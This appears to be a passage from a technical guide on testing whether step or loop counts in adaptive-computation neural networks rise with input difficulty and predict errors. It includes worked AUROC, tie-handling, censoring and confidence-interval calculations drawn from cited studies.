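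A shared solver also changes the computation. In *torchode*, Lienen and Günnemann (2022) found that, on batches of a standard oscillator test equation, solvers with a shared step size needed up to four times as many steps as solvers that treated each problem separately. The effective tolerance for one input also depends on the other inputs in the batch. If the solver averages squared errors over a batch of 100 equally large states, one input with a scaled error of 5 and 99 with none give an overall value of 0.5, so the solver accepts a step it would have rejected for that input alone. With learned models, the effect on the number of steps was small. Lienen and Günnemann attributed this to how little those models varied in numerical difficulty. If that explanation is right, the counts may not vary much between inputs either.

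The torchode solver keeps separate statistics for each problem in a batch, but some of them still depend on the other problems. In an example with five oscillators, the step counts were 201, 230, 227, 235 and 220, but the number of function evaluations was 1,412 for all five, because the program kept evaluating every problem until the slowest had finished. A developer who logged evaluations would wrongly conclude that the inputs were equally demanding. Developers can check for this by running a few dozen inputs one at a time and then again in a batch, with the same random seed for each input. If an input's count changes by more than rounding error could explain, the count depends partly on the batch.

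## Checking that the count rises with input difficulty

Four checks help show whether the logged counts are related to the inputs. The developer plots the distribution of counts, finds the share of inputs that reached the step cap, correlates the count with a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model, and tests whether accuracy falls when the network skips its iterations. Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a bad result on either of the first two can make the correlation meaningless. Even if the counts pass all four, a high count may not predict an error, since the network might run more steps on hard inputs and classify them correctly.

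### The distribution of counts

A histogram of the counts for a few hundred held-out inputs is enough to show whether they vary. Le Scao (2020), in *Neural Differential Equations for Single Image Super-Resolution*, trained a neural ODE to add detail to low-resolution images and recorded the solver's steps on 100 test images. The solver took 8 steps on 75 of them, 7 on 12 and 9 on 13. The count can't rank most pairs of these images by difficulty, because 59% of pairs have the same count. Le Scao attributes the clustering to image size, since each image covers about 40 of the patches used in training and mixes easy foreground with hard background. Counting steps for each patch separately might give a more varied signal.

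Even within this narrow distribution, the solver tended to take more steps on images that benefit from more computation. Le Scao also trained five conventional networks, from 1 to 20 blocks deep, on the same task. Deeper networks did consistently better on the images that took the solver 9 steps, but extra depth didn't always help on the 7-step images. These results don't measure misclassification, because the task has no right or wrong class.

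Some distributions of counts collapse to a single value. *RecurTrace* (2026) describes a language model that can repeat a block of three layers before it answers a mathematics question. With a halting unit of the kind Graves introduced, the model averaged 1.00 loops over 2,400 questions, and the minimum was one, so practically every question had the same count. The model also got 114 fewer answers right than a version that always ran two loops. A different halting unit, with a minimum of two loops, avoided the collapse, and its counts rose with difficulty.

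If the test inputs come in groups of known difficulty, a separate histogram for each group is more informative than one for the whole set. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) did this for PathFinder, a task in which a network judges whether two dots lie on the same dashed curve. They added halting units to recurrent vision networks and trained them on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments. The networks typically halted after 4 to 6 steps on 9-segment curves and took up to 9 steps on 24-segment curves, which were longer than any in training.

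### The share at the cap

Inputs at the cap all get the same count. If 30% of inputs reach the cap, at least 9% of all pairs are tied, and if 90% do, at least 81% are. There is no accepted limit for the share of inputs at the cap, but the share of tied pairs shows roughly how well the count can still distinguish inputs.

A low cap can turn the count into a yes-or-no signal. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapted three models that answer questions about images so that each could repeat part of its image processing. The model stops when two successive answers agree, or after three iterations. The first iteration has no earlier answer to compare with, so the count can only be 2 or 3. Mean counts were 2.1 or 2.2, so 10% to 20% of images reached the cap. The mean count still rose with the difficulty of the generated puzzles on all three models, which Han and colleagues had trained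 without difficulty labels.

The obvious remedy is to rerun the test inputs with a higher cap, provided the network still works when run for longer than in training. Veerabadran and colleagues trained their PathFinder networks with 12 iterations, so the cap doesn't explain why the networks stopped at 9 on the longest curves.

### Comparing the count with difficulty

The difficulty measure has to come from outside the model because otherwise the result may be circular. The count in an early-exit network, for example, is almost guaranteed to correlate with the confidences that determine it. Spearman's rank correlation is a suitable statistic because it compares the inputs' ranking by count with their ranking by difficulty. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

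Puzzles offer the cleanest measure of difficulty because whoever generates them knows their size. Veerabadran and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between the halting step and the length of the route through a maze. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports weaker correlations on Sudoku boards, 0.36 and 0.20, between two models' halting times and the number of blank cells. Larger puzzles can also differ in other ways, though. The maze images grew from 24 to 56 pixels across as the mazes got larger, so some of the extra steps may reflect image size. PathFinder doesn't have this problem, since all its images are 160 pixels across.

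### The area under an uncertainty curve

A network can run for a fixed number of steps and still yield a measure of effort. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, trained a recurrent network, usually for 40 steps, to output the evidence for each class. Strong evidence for one class means low uncertainty, and little evidence for any class means high uncertainty. If $\epsilon(t)$ is the uncertainty at time $t$, their measure is the area under its curve:

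$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\, dt.$$

Suppose the network's uncertainty over four steps is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for one image and 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The sums are 1.4 and 2.4. The final uncertainty is the same for both images, but the second sum is higher because the network took longer to settle on an answer.

Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the area measure on a network trained to classify mazes by whether a path joined two marked points. When a path did join them, the area correlated with path length at 0.84, but with straight-line distance at only 0.39. This is the strongest numerical result for difficulty among these studies. However, the network classified 99% of the mazes correctly, so the area varied widely among correct answers and there were hardly any errors to predict.

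The correlations with human reaction times were lower, at 0.31 for judging whether two dots lay on the same object, 0.31 for guessing which basket a falling ball would land in, and 0.19 for telling natural scenes from man-made ones. People also slow down when a maze path has more T-junctions, but the researchers found no such effect in the network. They suggest that the network may explore several paths at once, which a person can't easily do.

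On ambiguous images, the uncertainty often stayed high until the last step. A large area can therefore mean that the network settled late or never settled, so the log should also include the final uncertainty.

### Occlusion and human reaction times

Photographs have no problem size, so researchers have to make them harder or ask people how hard they are. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, did both with CIFAR-10. Their recurrent network runs all five of its steps on every image and computes class probabilities at each one. A small extra network assigns the steps weights $w_t$ that depend on the image and add up to one. The final answer is the weighted average of the five sets of probabilities, and "time used" is the weighted average of the step numbers:

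$$\text{time used} = \sum_{t=1}^{5} w_t\, t.$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, time used is 2.9, although the network has run five steps. Time used measures how much the answer relies on later steps, and a low value saves no computation. Training penalized time used, so it favored relying on later steps only where they improved the answer.

Butkus and colleagues made the images harder by covering part of each with a gray square, which the networks had never seen in training. As the square grew from nothing to 20% of the image, mean time used over ten networks rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, while accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%. Time used therefore rose with difficulty, but only by 5%, while the error rate became two and a half times as high. Whether a shift of 0.14 steps is noticeable on a single image depends on how much time used varies between images of the same kind.

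For the human comparison they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of about 50 human judgments of each of the 10,000 test images. Time used had a rank correlation of 0.299 with the median reaction time and 0.156 with how much people disagreed about the label. Since people are slower on images they disagree about, the first figure might only reflect the second. A partial correlation removes that influence. With $M$ for model time, $H$ for human reaction time and $D$ for disagreement, it is

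$$\rho_{MH \cdot D} = \frac{\rho_{MH} - \rho_{MD}\,\rho_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MD}^2)(1-\rho_{HD}^2)}}.$$

Reaction time and disagreement correlate at 0.565, and the formula gives about 0.26, only slightly less than the original 0.299. Even among the 3,565 images on which everyone agreed, the correlation was 0.213. The model therefore relies on later steps for some images that slow people down but don't make them disagree. This is a mixed result for a warning signal, because errors are unavoidable on ambiguous images, and the link with disagreement was weaker than the link with reaction time.

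These correlations also use each image's time averaged over 100 networks. Averaging removes variation between individual networks, so times logged from a single network would probably give lower correlations.

### When the data change

A count can also rise because the inputs are new to the network. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) combines a fast first guess, made in one pass through the network, with the slower updates of predictive coding. The updates stop when the average squared prediction error, summed over the layers, falls below 0.005, or after 100 iterations. The researchers trained the network on the lower MNIST digits and then switched to the higher ones. The number of iterations fell toward zero during training on the lower digits and rose sharply after the switch, because the network had not yet learned to make good first guesses for the new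 digits.

A handwritten 8 isn't much harder to read than a 3, so the rise mostly reflects unfamiliarity. The rise could help a developer notice when the data have changed. But by the end of the first phase, the network needed almost no iterations on any of the familiar digits, so the count can't separate the messy ones from the clear ones. A histogram of the counts for familiar digits would show this problem, which a developer would miss by looking only at the jump after the switch.

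### What each difficulty measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Known problem size | Ambiguity and unfamiliarity, and all inputs without a known size, such as ordinary photographs |
| Occlusion | Other sources of difficulty, and whether the square hid the animal's head or a patch of grass |
| Human reaction time | Inputs that are easy for people but hard for the network, and the reverse |
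| Human disagreement | Inputs that take people effort but lead them all to the same answer |

Each measure can also reflect something other than difficulty. A gray square is unfamiliar to a network trained on complete photographs, so a high count in the occlusion test might indicate unfamiliarity as well as difficulty. The CIFAR-10H reaction times include the time people took to find the right label on the screen and move the mouse to it. Most reaction times were between one and two seconds, and Butkus and colleagues estimate that these actions plausibly account for about a second.

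Ratings by people are another option, but they vary from person to person. In *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), ten judges rated the difficulty of images from six classes. Individual judges' ratings correlated with the model's estimate of difficulty at 0.12 to 0.87, while the combined ratings correlated at 0.54 to 0.81. The estimate was an internal value, not a step count, but averaging several judges' ratings is useful for checking either. It is safer to use two measures with different weaknesses, such as problem size on generated images of a fixed size and reaction times on photographs.

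### Prediction depth in networks with fixed computation

Before looped models became common, researchers looked for a similar signal in networks that run every layer on every input. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, the measure that Dong describes. They placed probes at the input, after particular layers and at the softmax output. Each probe classifies the input by a vote among the 30 nearest training examples. The prediction depth is the position of the earliest probe that agrees with the network's final answer and is followed only by probes that also agree.

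Suppose the probes at points 0 to 5 give cat, fox, fox, cat, cat and cat, and the network answers "cat". The prediction depth is 3. The first probe also gives "cat", but it doesn't count because the next two give "fox".

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet18 on each of four image collections, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. On the held-out images, answers with a smaller prediction depth were more likely to be right. An image's depth in one network also predicted how consistently 24 other networks, trained separately, gave the same answer to that image.

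The relationship with accuracy holds on average, but one group of images is an exception. The network settled at a small depth on these images and was nearly always wrong. For example, it classified some photographs of birds in flight against a blue sky as "airplane". Another group had a large depth when held out but a small one when included in training with the correct label. For the 100 most extreme of these, using the vote at the fourth layer instead of the final answer raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. This can't be done for new inputs because finding the group requires training on the correct labels.

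In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* extended the idea to pretrained language models. The tuned lens uses small trained probes to turn each layer's internal state into a prediction, and the depth is the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. On every task in the study, the model's predictions for examples with greater depth tended to have stabilized later in training. Baldock and colleagues had found the same in image networks. Both results compare a model's layers with that model's own training history, so neither meets the requirement for an outside measure of difficulty.

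Prediction depth also saves no computation. The original version runs the full network and, at each probe, searches through stored training examples, so it is better suited to studying a network than to warning users about its answers.

### Skipping the iterations

The last check is whether the iterations affect the answer. The developer passes the state from before the first iteration directly to the final classifier and measures accuracy again. If accuracy doesn't change, the number of iterations is at best a by-product of how the solver works.

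Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, calls this the substitution test and describes an equilibrium model that failed it. The model had to decide whether one node of a 16-node graph could be reached from another within a given number of links, up to eight. A search algorithm computed the true distance, so the problem size was known exactly. A small network computed a starting state, a solver updated it for up to 300 iterations, and a decoder produced the answer from the resulting state. The decoder also received the graph information directly.

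| Check | Result on the graph task |
|---|---|
| Distribution of counts | 99.9% of runs have the same count |
| Share at the cap | 99.9%, at 300 iterations |
| Correlation with true distance | 0.009 |
| Accuracy with the solver | 61.80% |
| Accuracy without the solver | 61.80% |

The first two rows rule out the count as a useful signal and make the correlation nearly redundant. Only one run in a thousand was below the cap, so the correlation could hardly have been much above 0.1, however well those few counts matched the distances.

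The last two rows show that the solver returned its starting state almost unchanged, which Singh calls "lazy identity collapse". The counts alone don't show this, because a model that uses 300 iterations on every input might be doing essential work each time. The average change was less than a millionth, and the strictest tolerance was also a millionth, so one would expect the solver to stop almost at once. A log of the residual at every iteration would help to explain why it ran for 300.

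The collapse likely happened because the decoder didn't need the solver. A version with no solver reached 61.52%, so training did little to make the solver compute anything. Singh first suspected a term in the update that pulled the state back to its starting point, but removing that term changed nothing. When the solver instead started from noisy states during training, it returned the noise, which the decoder learned to ignore.

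How the developer skips the iterations matters, because setting the solver's output to zero also removes any information in the starting state. On a second task, which tested whether a statement followed from a set of premises, zeroing the output in one run reduced accuracy from 91.77% to 47.74%, while passing on the starting state left it at 91.77%. Someone who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the solver's iterations were essential, because zeroing the output had also removed the starting state that the model needed.

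A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the iterations are useful either. In another run on the premises task, the solver diverged and moved the state far from its starting point. Bypassing the solver reduced accuracy from 81.77% to 32.58%, but zeroing its output raised accuracy to 83.23%, and a simple two-layer network with no solver reached 90.00%. The decoder had apparently adapted to a noisy input that reduced accuracy overall. The developer should therefore also check that the residuals are small and train a simple network without iterations for comparison.

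Singh's study covers one architecture and two yes-or-no tasks, so it can't show how common such a collapse is. The graph models had also memorized their training data and did little better on new graphs than the 50% expected by chance. On the graph task, the network that computed the starting state received no training signal because of a quirk in the program, which other equilibrium models may not have.

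Even a sound model can pass or fail the skip test depending on the inputs. In the hybrid network of Tschantz and colleagues, the first guess alone eventually became as accurate as the full procedure on familiar digits. When they trained the network on only 100 examples, the first guess was much less accurate, and the iterations made up for the lost accuracy. A developer who tests only easy inputs might wrongly conclude that the iterations never matter.

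A more detailed version of the test forces the network to answer after every iteration and plots accuracy for each level of difficulty. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) used forced exits to test models with up to six loops on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. If, for example, accuracy levels off after the second loop on two-operation expressions but keeps rising until the sixth on eight-operation ones, the later loops help on the long expressions but not the short ones. A stopping rule needs this pattern to be useful.

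Popescu and colleagues found that models could develop such a pattern without a learned halting unit if each loop had a fixed weight in the training loss. Simple confidence-based stopping rules added after training often matched or beat the learned units in the trade-off between accuracy and number of loops. So if forced exits show the pattern but the logged counts don't rise with difficulty, the developer can try another stopping rule before retraining the network.

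## Measuring how well the count predicts errors

A count that rises with input difficulty may still predict errors poorly. To test how well it predicts them, a developer runs the network on labelled inputs and records each input's count, whether the run hit the step cap, and whether the answer was wrong. The calculations are short, but mishandling ties or capped inputs can make a mediocre signal look good.

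### Separating the data

The labelled inputs must be new to the network, and the developer should use different ones to choose settings and to report results. If a developer tries ten refusal thresholds and reports the best result on the same inputs, that result will be partly due to luck. *ShiftGuard* keeps these uses strictly separate. It divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 45,000 to train the classifier, 2,000 to help choose among its saved versions, and three sets of 1,000 to build the warning scores and set the refusal thresholds. It uses the 10,000 official test images only at the end.

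A step count needs no fitting, so it can work with fewer data sets. The developer still has to choose the stopping rule's settings and the count above which the system refuses to answer, and should fix both before testing begins.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier can take at most 8 steps on each input. It labels 1,000 test inputs and gets 100 of them wrong. On 50 of the 1,000 inputs, it reaches the 8-step cap without meeting its stopping rule.

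| Count | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| 3–5 | 250 | 30 | 12% | 8.2% to 16.7% |
| 6–7 | 100 | 28 | 28% | 19.5% to 37.9% |
| Capped at 8 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 45.2% to 73.6% |

The error rate rises from each group to the next and the intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the count helps predict errors. This form of the result is also the most useful to a user, who can look up the error rate for an answer that took, say, seven steps.

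To calculate the AUROC, the developer treats the four groups as four scores and compares each of the 100 errors with each of the 900 correct answers, which makes 90,000 pairs. An error in the capped group ranks above the 880 correct answers in the lower groups and ties with the 20 in its own group. Each tie counts as half a point, so the total for that error is 890 points.

| Group of the error | Errors | Points for each | Total |
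|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 8 | 30 | 880 + 20/2 = 890 | 26,700 |
| 6–7 | 28 | 808 + 72/2 = 844 | 23,632 |
| 3–5 | 30 | 588 + 220/2 = 698 | 20,940 |
| 1–2 | 12 | 0 + 588/2 = 294 | 3,528 |

Dividing the total of 74,800 points by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.83. The benefit to the user depends on the count at which the system starts rejecting inputs.

| Inputs refused | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Correct answers refused |
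|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Capped | 95% | 7.4% | 20 |
| 6 steps or more | 85% | 4.9% | 92 |
| 3 steps or more | 60% | 2% | 312 |

Refusing inputs at random would leave the error rate at about 10% at any coverage. A perfect signal would lower it to 5.3% at 95% coverage and to zero at 90%. The count falls well short of that, mainly because 12 errors took only one or two steps, and removing them all would require refusing every input.

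AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, which evaluates programs that interpret genetic variants, counts this as a useful property. But it also means that AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers are discarded for each error caught. Suppose a better classifier made only a tenth as many errors, spread over the four groups in the same proportions, while the 900 correct answers stayed as they are. The AUROC would still be 0.83, but refusing the capped inputs would discard 20 correct answers to catch 3 errors instead of 30.

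Some researchers report only the average computation count for right answers and for wrong ones. These averages aren't enough to judge how well the count predicts errors, because that also depends on how much the counts vary within each group. In *SanSi* (2026), a decision model that can run up to eight loops stopped after 4.81 loops on average when it got an answerable question wrong and after 4.36 when it got one right. If the loop counts in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC would be about 0.56. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be about 0.74.

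### Ties

In the example, an error and a correct answer share a group in 16,272 of the 90,000 pairs, or 18%. A program that counts each tie as half gives 0.83. A program that sorts the inputs and then goes through them one at a time gives a result that depends on the order in the file. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, give the range. If $\tau$ is the share of such pairs that tie, the lowest and highest possible results are

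$$\text{AUROC} - \frac{\tau}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{AUROC} + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the example, the result can be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.92. Song and Lee found this fault in a standard evaluation of programs that detect unusual events in surveillance video. When the programs gave many tied ratings, the results for the best and worst orders differed by 31 percentage points on average.

Ties cause a similar problem for the precision–recall curve, another common way to score a warning. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the system flags. In the example, flagging the capped inputs gives 60% precision and 30% recall, and no other threshold has higher precision. The area under the curve should be about 0.37, using only the precision each threshold achieves. Some software draws straight lines between the points, starting from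 an imaginary point with 100% precision. This raises the area to 0.49, although the counts are the same.

Ties between scores also lose information. Song and Lee asked vision-language models whether images showed a defect. They scored the responses using either the chosen answer alone or the probability-weighted average of all possible answers. On photographs of industrial objects, the mean AUROC was 63% with the chosen answer and 83% with the weighted average. Using the probabilities only to break ties between identical answers recovered at least 95% of the average gap on every benchmark.

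Step counts lose information in a similar way. A developer can break ties with the last confidence or residual, but should report the AUROC with and without the tie-breaker, because any improvement comes from the tie-breaker rather than the count. Raising the cap may not help much. When Song and Lee allowed 91 ratings, the models used about 13 of them on average for the surveillance videos.

*RecurTrace* reports an extreme case in which a language model, required to run at least two loops, stopped at exactly two on 97.3% of 2,400 mathematics questions and ran longer on only 65. If 40% of the answers were wrong, the AUROC for predicting errors from the loop count would be only about 0.53, even if all 65 longer runs gave wrong answers. These counts therefore can't be a good general warning of error, although the extra loops improved accuracy.

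### Inputs at the cap

The true count for a capped input is unknown, because the input might have met the stopping rule at step 9, at step 900 or never. Statisticians call such a value censored, because it is known only to exceed a limit.

The cap of 8 steps has little effect on AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores. An input that would have taken more than 8 steps still ranks above every input that stopped earlier, whatever its exact count would have been. But an average that counts capped inputs as 8 steps will be too low, and by a larger amount for errors if they reach the cap more often.

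In the example, dropping the capped inputs because their counts are incomplete would lower the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.78 and the error rate from 10% to 7.4%. This would make the signal look worse and the classifier look better than they are. Merging the capped inputs with those that took 6 or 7 steps lowers the AUROC only to 0.82, but the developer could then no longer refuse only the capped inputs, which have by far the highest error rate.

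Ranking the capped group highest also assumes that it has the highest error rate, which the developer should check on the data used to choose thresholds. A solver that oscillates between two states might reach the cap on inputs that the final layer classifies correctly. If capped inputs had a 5% error rate, ranking them highest would make the signal worse.

A model can fail at the cap in different ways. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), on networks that solve puzzles, separates wrong answers from timeouts, in which the model finds no solution after several trials. A capped classifier outputs a class either way, so its output doesn't show which inputs it might have classified correctly with more time.

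Some evidence suggests that extra time helps on capped inputs. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) describes an experiment on compressed Sudoku networks. If the halting unit had not ended a run by a cap of at most 16 steps, the network got one, two or four more steps at higher numerical precision. The average score over 20 models was 73.2, compared with 71.3 when the same number of extra steps went to randomly chosen puzzles. Reaching the cap therefore identified puzzles that benefited from more computation, though the advantage was small. It also follows that the error rate of a capped group depends on the cap, so a developer who changes the cap has to repeat the test.

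The random assignment in that experiment is a useful check for any count. The developer shuffles the counts among the inputs many times and recalculates the AUROC each time. The shuffled AUROCs should cluster around 0.5, and the real AUROC should be well outside their range.

### How certain the numbers are

The intervals in the first table use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the range of true error rates compatible with the observed number of errors. The interval for capped inputs is 28 percentage points wide because only 50 inputs were capped. A claim that "60% of capped answers are wrong" should therefore include the number of capped inputs.

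The *bootstrap* is a common way to calculate a confidence interval for the AUROC. A program draws 1,000 inputs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The standard large-sample formula gives 0.79 to 0.87 for the example, and a bootstrap should give nearly the same. More than 90% of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 errors, so adding thousands of correct answers would hardly narrow the interval. An accurate classifier therefore needs a very large test set. One that is wrong on 1% of inputs needs about 10,000 inputs to produce 100 errors.

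The bootstrap has to resample independent units. Song and Lee resample whole videos because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A developer with several photographs of the same animal, or several counts from the same text, should likewise resample them as a group.

The hardest question is whether a refusal rule keeps the error rate below a given limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the developer chooses the rule using the 1,000 inputs in the example. Refusing inputs that take 6 or more steps leaves 42 errors in 850 answers, an observed rate of 4.9%. But the 95% upper bound on the true rate is above 6%, so the rule might well exceed the limit on new inputs.

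*ShiftGuard* requires the upper bound itself to be within the limit and corrects for the number of rules considered. With the four rules in the example, the developer would allow each bound a 1.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. Only the rule that refuses every input taking 3 or more steps then qualifies, with a bound just under 4%. This stricter requirement lowers coverage from 85% to 60%. The guarantee covers only future inputs from the same source as the test data.

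With more calibration data, a classifier can answer more images while staying within an error limit. In *ShiftGuard*, with 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, the classifier using the best score answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold on a score based on distances between internal representations met the limit.

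### Racing chains on Sudoku

*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) makes the most direct claim that speed indicates correctness. Dillon ran Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that repeatedly revise a proposed solution, on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Three separately trained networks each worked on four rotated versions of every puzzle, giving 12 parallel runs, or chains, per puzzle. A halting unit could end each chain after any step.

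| Result on Sudoku-Extreme | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Puzzles on which any of the 12 chains halted at the first step | 99.2% |
| Puzzles that needed eight or more steps | 78% |
| All puzzles, using the first chain to halt | 97.2% |
| All puzzles, averaging the chains' probabilities | 91.5% |

At least one chain halted at the first step on 86.3% of the puzzles. If the figures all describe the same run, these fast answers still include about a quarter of the errors, because most answers are fast. Splitting the puzzles into two groups, by whether a chain halted at the first step or only later, would give an AUROC of about 0.82, close to the value in the worked example. The count is therefore clearly useful for predicting errors, but far from perfect.

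The 99.2% accuracy is for the group of chains, not for any one network. Any of the 12 chains can be the one that halts at the first step. If the chains were independent, each would need to halt there on only 15% of puzzles for at least one to do so on 86%. Real chains tend to halt early on the same easy puzzles, so the share for a single chain is probably higher. Still, a developer who sees one network halt after one step can't assume 99.2% accuracy. Dillon's analysis of a single baseline network is more relevant to that case. On the puzzles that network failed, fewer than 5% of runs halted before step 8.

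The result also depends on how the halting unit learned. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, give the training loss for these networks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \text{CE}(\text{proposed grid}, y) + \text{BCE}\big(\hat{q},\, \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]\big).$$

The left-hand term penalizes wrong digits. In the other term, $\hat{q}$ is the halting unit's score, and $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]$ is 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 otherwise. Unlike the units in Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet, this halting unit is trained to predict whether the answer is correct. The network halts when the predicted probability of a correct grid exceeds 0.5. An early halt means that this probability passed 0.5 early, which helps explain why early answers are usually right.

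The first chain to halt also has a high predicted probability of being right, so its beating the average of the chains doesn't show that speed itself matters. A fairer comparison would let the chains run and pick the one with the highest halting score. Sghaier and colleagues tested that method by adding random noise to a single network's internal state to create many different runs of each puzzle, then choosing the run with the highest score. With 100 runs, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.3% to 98.75%. This result isn't directly comparable with Dillon's 97.2%, because the number of runs, their length and the source of variety differ.

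Sghaier and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing on one set of 313 pencil puzzles of five types. Choosing the most confident of 100 runs gave 94.6% accuracy. Stopping at the first run to pass a predicted probability of 0.9 gave 94.2% with 16 runs in parallel and 92.3% with 50. In this test, speed was therefore no better than confidence as a guide to the right answer, and it was worse with more parallel runs because a larger group is more likely to contain a run that is confident early but wrong. But when the runs went one after another, stopping at the first confident one was just as accurate and took 76 steps per puzzle instead of 1,600.

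### When convergence means a right answer

Training a halting unit to predict correctness is one way to connect the end of a computation with the right answer. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Flow Reasoning Models* that this connection can also arise in a network without a halting unit, but does not always.

Their networks start from random noise and turn it into a solution in stages. At each step, the network receives its own previous proposal as an extra input and outputs new probabilities for every cell of the grid. The residual $r_k$ is the difference between successive sets of probabilities $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$, averaged over the cells:

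$$r_k = D_{\text{SKL}}(p_k, p_{k-1}).$$

Here $D_{\text{SKL}}$ is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. If convergence indicates correctness, a large residual should be a warning that the grid is wrong.

The researchers compared two training methods for the same architecture. In the conventional method, the previous proposal comes from a single pass that starts from a mixture of noise and the correct solution. But in actual use, proposals come from many successive passes and contain mistakes that the network was never trained to correct. The other method, Fixed-Point Forcing, builds the proposal by running the network repeatedly, as in actual use, and then trains the network to produce the correct solution from that proposal.

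| Training method | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved | AUROC of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32.6% | 0.50 |
| Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 1.00 |

With conventional training, the residual shrank as the network ran longer, but the predictions moved further from the true solution. The network settled on wrong grids as readily as on right ones. Such false fixed points can also arise in other iterative networks. With Fixed-Point Forcing, the network settled when the grid was right and kept changing when it was wrong.

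An AUROC of 1.00 calls for some caution. The test set had 1,000 puzzles, so a network that solves 99.2% of them gets only about eight final answers wrong. If the calculation also includes grids from earlier iterations, it covers many more errors, but part of the task is then the easier one of telling unfinished grids from finished ones. Helbling and colleagues also say that convergence is not a formal certificate of correctness.

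The score is also a residual rather than a step count. A count based on it would probably show much of the same difference between the two methods. In the conventional network, there is little reason to expect wrong grids to take longer to settle. A developer needs labelled data to tell which case applies, since the residuals shrink in both.

### Recalling stored facts

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, tested a stopping rule. They trained transformers with four or eight loops on invented biographies of up to 100,000 people, then tested recall of each person's birth city, university, employer, major and birth date. The rule stopped the model at the first loop where its highest probability, averaged over the words or word fragments of the answer, reached a threshold $\tau$.

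Some models learned only from the answer after the last loop, while others learned from the answers after every loop, with a separate small adjustment before the output layer for each loop. Both kinds were right about 80% of the time when they ran every loop, but confidence after the early loops had a very different meaning in each kind.

| Training, with 100,000 people | Threshold | Four loops | Eight loops |
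|---|---|---|---|
| Every loop | 0.99 | 0 of 35,874 wrong answers ever reached the threshold | 7 of 34,533 did |
| Last loop only | 0.5 | 4% accuracy when stopping at the threshold | 1% accuracy |

The models that learned only from the last loop stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average and were almost always wrong. Their training had not required the probabilities after the first loop to be meaningful. No threshold in the tested range came within half a percentage point of the full run's accuracy. With fewer people to remember, some thresholds came that close, but they saved few loops.

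With training at every loop, the loop count predicted errors well. In the four-loop model, every query that the full run got wrong used all four loops, while those it got right stopped after 1.75 loops on average. Every run takes at least one loop, so at most a quarter of the right answers can have used all four, and the AUROC must be at least 0.87. If the model refused every query that used all four loops, it would avoid those errors and still answer between 60% and 80% of the queries.

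But the extra loops rarely changed the answer. Stopping every query after one loop would have lowered the four-loop model's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. The model used the later loops mainly on wrong answers that stayed wrong, so the count was in effect a confidence threshold that required extra computation. Confidence after the first loop might have predicted errors nearly as well.

The errors may also have been unusually easy to identify. Accuracy was about 80% in every model, regardless of how many people it had memorized, which could mean that most errors came from one of the five kinds of question. If so, the count might mainly separate that kind of question from the others. Computing the AUROC separately for each kind would test this. The figures come from one training run per configuration, and when the model predicted the later parts of a birth date, the test gave it the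 correct earlier parts.

### What training has to supply

In all of these experiments, the number of steps became informative because something in training connected stopping with correctness. Iteration alone did not make it informative in the conventional flow model or in the models trained only on the last loop.

For a confidence rule, the training loss has to include the answer at every step where the rule can stop. In the fact-recall models, this improved the signal with almost no effect on what they could recall after the last loop. For a convergence rule, the network has to be trained on the imperfect states it produces. Otherwise, nothing in its training teaches it to move away from a wrong state. A halting unit has to be trained with correctness as its target.

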